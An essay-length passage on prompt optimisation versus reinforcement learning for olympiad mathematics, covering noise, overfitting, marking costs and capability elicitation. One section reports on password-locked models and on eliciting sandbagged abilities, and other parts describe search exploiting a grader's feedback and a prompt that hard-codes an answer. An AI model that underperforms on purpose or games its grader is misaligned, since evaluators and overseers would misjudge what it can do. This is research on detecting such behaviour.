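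The failed full-set run in the table scored each candidate prompt on one response to each of the 30 problems. A score based on 30 responses can have a standard error of nine points, more than the gain that the best pair later produced. RL can in principle add up weak signals over many steps, but it did not do so in this run.

The figure of 800 is somewhat too high, because it treats every response as equally uncertain. If half of the problems are ones the model either always or never solves, whichever prompt it gets, the figure roughly halves. Comparing the prompts on the same problems gives this reduction, because differences in difficulty then cancel. But more responses to the same 30 problems only show more precisely which prompt is better on those 30. To predict performance on a new exam, the searcher needs more problems, and adding problems made the prompts look alike on the AIME.

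### When every response fails

Suppose a model proves a hard problem once in a million tries, and a new prompt raises the rate tenfold, to one in 100,000. A searcher who draws a thousand responses with the new prompt still has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no correct proof. Both prompts will almost always score zero in such a test, and so will a prompt that makes the model worse.

Someone who already knew the old prompt's success rate could detect the improvement with about 300,000 responses. In a sample that size, the new prompt would have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least two correct proofs, compared with 4 per cent for the old one. At 10,000 tokens per response, testing one prompt on one problem would take three billion tokens. An evolutionary search would have to repeat this test for every candidate in every generation.

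Prompt search also gets no signal when the model already solves every problem. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tried four kinds of optimizer on qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model, and found no significant gain in accuracy. The model already solved all 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, so no prompt could raise its score there. The optimizers worked with as few as five development and eight validation examples, so they could easily have missed small gains on other tasks. Prompt search can work on mathematics when the model solves some of the problems but not all. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA raised two reasoning models' scores on the fairly easy MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent and from 82.8 to 90.4.

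Partial credit would help with hard problems, because prompts that never produce a full solution could still earn different scores. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes how it helped when RL was used to train the weights of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tasks the model had never solved completely, each marked by a set of separate tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed led to occasional full successes, at a rate below 1 per cent, and ordinary all-or-nothing rewards then raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent. A final answer has no parts to reward in this way. Proofs can earn partial marks, as they do at the IMO, but a prompt that reliably earns one point for the easy first step may be no closer to a complete proof.

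### What RL does with a rare success

Training a model's weights with RL has the same limitation, since a group of responses that all fail produces no update. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a common training set within 32 tries, so the model would at first learn nothing from much of that set.

Once a single response succeeds, however, RL gets much more out of it than a prompt search does. If one response in 16 is correct, the formula used for DeepSeek-R1 gives it an advantage of about 3.9, and training then raises the probability of each of its tokens in the context where it occurred. In a response of 10,000 tokens, that includes the few at which the model chose the right method. A search that uses only scores counts the response as one more correct answer and ignores its text. GEPA uses the text, but has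 to turn what it finds into general advice.

RL can also keep gains from strategies that conflict when put in a single prompt. It can train a model to try small cases on one kind of problem and set up coordinates on another, depending on the problem's wording. A prompt can state such rules too, but a prompt search has to discover all of them and fit them into one text that helps on average. RL updates also make successes more frequent, so the next batch usually carries more signal.

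This may be why RL on weights can generalise from so few examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on one or two examples can work as well as training on thousands. One of these examples is a simple physics-themed algebra problem that the base model could almost solve already, and its reference answer is slightly wrong (12.8 instead of about 12.7). By contrast, a prompt writer trained on one problem learned little that helped on other exams.

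Gains on easy problems do not always carry over to harder ones. When Qu and colleagues mixed easy problems with hard ones in RL, the model improved on the easy ones first and then progressed more slowly on the hard ones than it did when trained without the easy ones. They attribute this to ray interference, in which updates from problems the model can already solve crowd out learning on the rest. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the opposite on a graph-search task, where adding easier examples was the only remedy that worked. Denser rewards, diversity incentives and better credit assignment all failed. The likely reason for the difference is that easy and hard graph searches require the same skill, whereas an easy algebra problem may have nothing in common with a hard geometry problem. In a small test by Qu and colleagues, a closely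 related easy problem helped slightly, and an unrelated one slowed learning.

### Starting from part of a human solution

POPE, the method that Qu and colleagues propose, uses prompts to get RL started on problems that the model cannot solve:

1. Take a written solution to a hard problem and cut it off at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the model completes the problem correctly at least once. If no opening works, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
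3. Put this opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
4. Run RL on an equal mix of problems with and without such openings.

The model is never trained to reproduce the human text. It gets rewards only for its own continuations, and at test time it works without help. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each of the hard problems in the table in all 128 tries, and these were also the training problems. All figures are percentages.

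| RL training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with partial solutions | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

The first row shows that a model can fail a problem 128 times and still have some chance of solving it. When the researchers sampled again, the untrained model solved some of the problems, and such successes also gave ordinary RL a starting point. Partial solutions helped most when the training mix included many easy problems. Ordinary supervised training on the full human solutions did far worse, cutting the AIME score to 33.9 per cent.

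Qu and colleagues think the skill transfers because the model restates and rechecks the given steps, and so learns to continue from positions it might also reach alone. To test this, they told the model to use the partial solution without repeating any of it. It then did better on problems with a partial solution and worse on those without. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar technique, in which developers training a large model added partial sketches of the reasoning to hard problems and gradually withdrew them.

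POPE confirms that a few lines of text can take a model from almost certain failure to occasional success, but those lines are specific to one problem and were written by a person who had solved it. RL uses the resulting successes to change the model, so the gains remain when the hint is removed, while a prompt search can store what it learns only in the prompt. A prompt search could still use the idea by comparing general prompts on problems that come with a partial solution, where scores are above zero. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and the best prompt for finishing a proof may not be the best one for starting it.

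Training the weights with RL also gained more than prompting on the 2025 AIME. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved by about 14 points with RL (last row of the table), compared with seven from the best prompt in *p1*, although Qu and colleagues allowed responses twice as long.

### Overfitting to a handful of problems

A prompt chosen on a few problems may suit only those problems. Gao and colleagues print a GEPA prompt that contains most of a solution to one of its training problems and ends with "Final answer must be 23", an instruction that is wrong for nearly every other problem.

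Learning theory gives a guarantee against this, but only for large samples. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a classical bound to prompts. For a single prompt of L tokens from a vocabulary of T, tuned on n examples, with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((L ln T + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

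The margin grows with L ln T, the logarithm of the number of possible prompts, because a larger choice offers more chances of a lucky fit. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 95 per cent confidence and the 30 problems of two AIME papers, the margin for a two-token prompt is 66 percentage points. With only two problems it is 255 points, which guarantees nothing. A 100-token prompt needs about 58,000 problems for a margin of ten points, far fewer than the 945,000 in Yu and colleagues' theorem but still too many to be practical.

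The guarantee is tighter for naturally worded prompts. Akinwande and colleagues replace L ln T with −ln P(prompt), where P is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt. If each of the 100 tokens has a probability of one in 20, the requirement falls to about 16,000 problems. This version was tight for image classifiers with large datasets. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error below 32 per cent when the actual error was 26 per cent. But with 20 images per class on a simpler dataset, it guaranteed only an error below 63 per cent when the actual error was 14 per cent.

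Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, say that such bounds are generally uninformative below about 1,000 examples. They got an informative bound from at most 160 examples by first telling the language model what the task was, which made relevant prompts more probable. For a prompt that detects hate speech, the bound on the error was 47 per cent and the measured error was 11 per cent. A longer prompt tuned for accuracy alone had an error of 8.7 per cent in training and 14.1 per cent on new examples.

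A prompt can work on new problems even when the guarantee is empty. The prompt from the best pair in *p1* did better on all four new exams and helped a larger model from the same family. But the searcher couldn't have known this from the two training problems and had to test the prompt on others.

Choosing the best of many candidates adds a bias of its own. If k equally good prompts compete on n problems, the winner will seem to beat the starting prompt by about

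(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference in score between a candidate and the starting prompt. In one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, an optimizer made 20 comparisons on 50 MATH-500 problems with σ = 0.24, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 8.3 points. The run reported a gain of 6.0, which shrank to 0.4 on new problems.

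Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same bias in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. When prompts were selected using 16 problems, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those problems than on new ones. With 256 problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but at most 39 per cent of later rewrites were real improvements. These tasks were easier than the AIME, so a search on olympiad problems would probably have to pick out rarer improvements from noisier scores.

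### The cost of marking proofs

In all of these experiments, a program could mark the answers almost instantly. If the answers were proofs that took ten minutes each to mark, distinguishing a prompt that scores 47 per cent from one that scores 54 per cent would require marking about 1,600 of them, which would take 267 hours. Marking the 960 responses in a single training step of the kind used in *p1* would take 160 hours.

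An automatic marker is cheaper, but its mistakes blur the comparison. If it accepts a share a of correct proofs and a share b of wrong ones, a prompt with true success rate p gets an average score of

b + (a − b)p,

so every real difference shrinks by the factor a − b. The general release of Nemotron, in the test by Moshkov and colleagues, accepted 77.2 per cent of correct proofs and 31.6 per cent of wrong ones after eight readings. With that marker, the 800 responses per prompt become about 3,800.

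Even a strict marker is of little practical use for comparing prompts when correct proofs are very rare. Moshkov and colleagues' strictest combination accepted 19 per cent of correct proofs and 1.1 per cent of wrong ones. If those rates held here, distinguishing a prompt that succeeds once in a million attempts from one that succeeds once in 100,000 would take nearly 70 billion responses per prompt, because wrongly accepted proofs would vastly outnumber correct ones. Their test proofs were unusually hard to judge, so the number of responses needed could be much lower, but it would have to fall by a factor of several thousand before the search became remotely practical.

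A search can also exploit the marker. When Yang and Li ran GEPA with gpt-6 on a financial-analysis task, the optimized prompt included rules reconstructed from the marker's feedback, and they attributed about a quarter of the gain to those rules. In a search for proof prompts, anything that made wrong proofs more convincing would also raise the score.

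## How can a missing prompt be told from a missing ability?

When a prompt search on hard problems ends without a single correct proof, the search may have missed a good prompt, or the model may be unable to write these proofs with any prompt. The scores are zero either way, so we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### The case for blaming the search

The claim that search is the main obstacle rests on three premises:

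1. A base model already has every ability that an olympiad proof requires.
2. Some prompt of practical length, fixed before the exam, would make the model use those abilities reliably.
3. Base models have not produced gold-medal proofs because nobody has found that prompt.

There is some evidence for each. With enough tries, base models solve many contest problems that have short answers, and they can carry out individual reasoning steps if an RL-trained model controls the timing. Two-token cues have matched a small RL run on several exams. Few people would have thought of the best prompt in *p1*, and searches on the full set of AIME problems missed it.

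Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers. The premises can also fail separately. A model might have every ability but need different guidance at different points in a proof, which a fixed prompt may be unable to give. The first premise would then be true and the second false, and searching for a better prompt would not help. The third premise is hard to assess because no published search appears to have optimized a prompt for full olympiad proofs on a base model.

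### The rival account: too many chances to go wrong

The rival explanation is that base models make too many mistakes over a long proof, fail to catch them when checking, or cannot produce some steps at all.

Suppose a proof has n steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability e, and it never repairs a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a sound proof is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 2 per cent error rate and 60 steps, that is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent.

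| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 60 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 82% |

A model that proves each problem 30 per cent of the time has about a 1 per cent chance of producing five complete proofs out of six. To prove each problem 80 per cent of the time, it would have to cut its error rate at each step from 2 per cent to 0.37 per cent.

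A prompt might lower the error rate per step, e, by getting the model to write more carefully or check its work. If the model finds and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the error rate falls to e(1 − c). With c at 80 per cent, a 2 per cent error rate becomes 0.4 per cent, and 79 per cent of 60-step proofs end up correct. With c at 50 per cent, only 55 per cent do. The benefit of asking for checking therefore depends on how well the model can spot its own errors, which nobody seems to have measured for base models on olympiad proofs. Even after RL, the general release of Nemotron accepted nearly a third of the wrong proofs in a hard test all eight times it read them.

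Strong models also have trouble with reliability. Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 contests found that GPT-5 scored 69 per cent on the hardest AIME problems but solved each at least once in four tries. Epoch AI therefore classed the misses as unreliability, not inability. The experimental systems that won gold that summer solved the three easiest IMO problems in their only attempt. They were built partly with RL, so this is some evidence that RL can make a model reliable, but it doesn't show whether a prompt could.

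Mistakes may also be concentrated in one step. On a 60-step proof, a model that always gets 59 steps right and gets the remaining step right 30 per cent of the time succeeds about as often as a model with a 2 per cent error rate on every step. A researcher could tell the two apart by supplying the beginning of a known proof, as POPE does in training. If errors are spread evenly, supplying the first 30 steps would raise the success rate from about 30 to 55 per cent, and each further step would help a little. If step 20 is the difficult one, supplying 19 steps would change nothing, and supplying 20 would raise the success rate to 100 per cent. Evenly spread errors would call for a prompt that makes the model more careful, while a single difficult step would call for one that helps it find a particular idea.

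### How much does a failed prompt prove?

After experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A correct answer that the model could hardly have guessed shows that it has the knowledge, but a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was unclear or the sampling settings were poor. For example, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but tested them through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

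Failures still count for something. How much they count depends on how likely the search was to succeed if a working prompt existed. Let w be our initial probability that such a prompt exists, and s the chance that the search would find it if it does. After a failed search, the probability that a working prompt exists is

w(1 − s) / (1 − ws).

Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that a good prompt exists. If a search had a 5 per cent chance of finding such a prompt if it existed, failure lowers that probability only to 49 per cent. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, failure lowers it to 9 per cent. Searches on hard mathematics probably have a low chance of success because the scores they rely on are so noisy. Small base models failed some contest problems 1,024 times, which is better evidence than a handful of failures, but only about the prompts that the researchers used.

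A prompting method's failure on some tasks is more informative if the method works on others. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, built a scaffold in which a model repeatedly picks from ten specialised prompts, for jobs such as breaking up a question or checking an answer. They ran it on Qwen3 models with the trained reasoning mode switched off. With large enough models, the scaffold matched or beat the reasoning mode on arithmetic and code, but it fell short on tasks involving risk, such as deciding how far to inflate a balloon that may burst. However, the models had already received the training behind the reasoning mode, and the mathematics version of the scaffold could use tools, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

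### A step that models missed in 2025

In *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a 2025 post on his blog Lemmata, Greg Burnham describes a good example of a failed prompt. It concerns Problem 2 of that year's USAMO, the American proof contest. As stated in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 USAMO Problems*, the problem starts with a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of the form aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ that divides P has at least one zero among its coefficients. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

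The usual solution first reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. If all the roots of P are real, we can choose any k + 1 of them and let Q be the polynomial with exactly those roots. Q meets the same conditions as P, because anything that divides Q also divides P. So if we can prove the result for degree k + 1, Q must have a nonreal root, which is a contradiction because we chose only real roots. This reduction is standard, and the harder parts of the proof come later.

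None of the models MathArena had tested made this reduction. Burnham sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high dozens more times and never saw it. He then wrote a prompt that asked the models for as many observations, lemmas and reductions as possible, and said they didn't need to solve the problem. They produced many ideas, but not this reduction. But when he asked o4-mini-high whether the reduction made sense, it correctly explained why it did.

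So the model could justify the step but did not come up with it. Burnham considered three explanations: the step might be harder to think of than it looks, a better prompt or more samples might produce it, or the models might have had too little training on proofs. His samples can't rule out the second explanation, since even 50 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent. A reader of the post suggested adding worked examples of such techniques to the prompt, a small version of the handbook that strict prompting allows. The post includes no test of this.

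Later models very probably solved the problem. According to Epoch AI, xAI reported that an internal run of Grok 4 Heavy had solved the two problems on that exam with a difficulty rating of 8. Epoch AI doesn't say which problems these were, but Burnham describes Problem 2 as one of the exam's medium-difficulty problems, which fits that rating. Scores on the whole contest have also risen. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models within hours of the 2025 exam's release, and none scored above 30 per cent. Enterprise DNA reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent on the 2026 exam.

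These successes don't show what was wrong in 2025, because the newer models have different weights. A better comparison is Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, which also has a natural first step that reduces it to a small case. Epoch AI notes that no publicly available model solved it in MathArena's test, and that the experimental gold-medal systems needed paragraphs of algebra for a reduction that takes one sentence in a human solution. But Huang and Yang's loop of prompts later got a full solution from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had failed, eventually without a hint. So the model had the ability and the earlier test had not brought it out, though the model had been through RL and the loop was prompting only in the loose sense.

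### Models with a password

To test how well a method detects hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not.

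Researchers trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Most of the training prompts without the password contained a wrong one, so that other odd phrases would not unlock the ability. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Such a model is built to have both the ability and a short prompt that unlocks it, so if a method fails to bring the ability out, the method is at fault.

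Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, including contest mathematics from the MATH dataset, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn the mathematics for thousands of other problems from one solution, so the training must have unlocked an ability it already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the solutions used for training came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level.

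RL without example solutions usually recovered the coding ability, but it did poorly on MATH when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model almost never wrote a correct solution that RL could reward. Since the model had the ability and a prompt that unlocked it existed, this result supports the idea that search can be the obstacle, at least in a model built to make search difficult.

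Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied the internal activity of eleven locked models and found a possible reason why such searches get stuck. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) They identified directions in that activity that separate a model's locked state from its unlocked one, and restored nearly all the hidden performance by setting the activity along those directions to its unlocked value. When they moved the activity there gradually in one model, accuracy stayed low until about 60 per cent of the way and then rose steeply. If prompts work similarly, a prompt that moves the model halfway will score no better than a useless one, and a search that relies on small improvements will miss it.

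### Prompting against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is not always better than prompting at bringing out a hidden ability. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared the two on models instructed to answer wrongly and on password-locked models. For the fine-tuning, they trained only a small adapter on a few correct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

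| Model | What hides the ability | Five worked examples | Prefilled opening | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Instruction | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction | 20.0 | 27.8 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 51.3 | 42.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 73.0 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Mistral (base) | Password | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 |
| Mistral (instruct) | Password | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 |

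The password rows come from a separate experiment, so their scores can't be compared with those above them. On two of the first four models, fine-tuning recovered far more than either kind of prompt. On the locked Mistral models, five worked examples and prefilling both did much better than fine-tuning. Someone who had only fine-tuned the last model would have badly underestimated it. Results also varied a lot between fine-tuning runs, and Greenblatt et al. and Le et al. got much better results from fine-tuning their own locked models, so the training details probably matter. It makes sense to try several methods and report the best score.

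It is unclear how far these results apply to base models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for their own reasons. A base model isn't hiding anything, but it may never have written a complete olympiad proof. In contrast, on most tasks Greenblatt and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model to do the task well and had the locked model imitate that copy when given the password, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to bring back. They consider their results less informative about ordinary, unintended failures than about deliberate underperformance.

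### A test for olympiad proofs

The same approach could still help with base models. A researcher could fine-tune one on perhaps a dozen long, correct proofs, with all the working, and then test it on new olympiad problems that need different ideas. If it proved many more of them than before, the ability was probably there already, since a dozen proofs can't teach much mathematics. The number of examples has to stay small, because the 338,000 that Li and colleagues used for SU-01 could have taught the model a great deal.

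Successful fine-tuning on a dozen proofs would support the claim that the model already has the ability, but not the claim that a prompt can elicit it, because a prompt may not be able to reproduce what fine-tuning does. The next step is to put the same proofs in the original model's prompt. If that works as well as fine-tuning, those proofs are a working prompt. If only fine-tuning works, the model has the ability but prompts may not be able to elicit it, and further searching looks less promising. If neither works, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may have been too few or badly chosen. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

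The test also needs reliable marking. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for getting true answers out of models when no correct answers are available to train on. In some of their tests, most methods picked up the most prominent feature, such as a statement's political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed. With proofs, a method could favour polished writing over sound arguments, and nobody would know unless an expert marked the proofs.

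### When the baseline is the problem

A poor prompt can also make training look more effective than it is. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for reasoning and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than developers' reports or standardised tests did. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than the original model did under a proper test. The original models' reported scores were probably low because of unsuitable answer formats, sampling temperatures or length limits, and programs that failed to extract the answer from a response.

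One of the seven had reported that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from about 49 per cent by 21.4 points even with random rewards, and by 28.8 points with correct ones. Chandak and colleagues pointed to a standardised test in which the model scored about 64 per cent before RL. From that baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 and 14 points. The higher baseline is plausible because the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 69 per cent in Liu and colleagues' comparison of prompt templates.

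Critics replied that a better test might also raise the trained model's score, so the gain could survive. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both versions should ideally go through the same test, but said they couldn't do this because, as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released. Their result therefore shows only that the papers had not established the RL gains, not that the gains were illusory. The work on RL with one training example is another of the seven, so part of its result may also come from a weak baseline.

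### What a score should come with

A model's score is a lower bound on what it could do with the best prompt, provided that the marking is sound and the answers were not in the training text. But the difference between two models' scores is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the gap between their abilities. If a base model scores 49 per cent and its RL-trained version 78, the gap with the best prompt for each could be larger or smaller than 29 points, depending on which model had the less suitable prompt.

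Researchers who compare the two should therefore put similar effort into prompting both, and report what they did. Readers need the full prompts and templates, the number of other prompts tried, and the problems used to choose among the prompts. They also need the sampling settings, the length limit, and the share of responses with no readable answer, since a high share suggests a formatting problem. Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to release the trained weights and the individual responses, so that others can check the marking or try a better prompt.

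A claim that a model can't do something needs more evidence than a claim that it can. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on an olympiad problem, samples 500 responses with each, and finds no correct proof. These 10,000 failures rule out only success rates above about 0.6 per cent for each prompt, and they aren't direct evidence about prompts the team didn't try. The claim would be much stronger if the team had also run the same search on a password-locked model of similar size and reported how often the search recovered the hidden ability.
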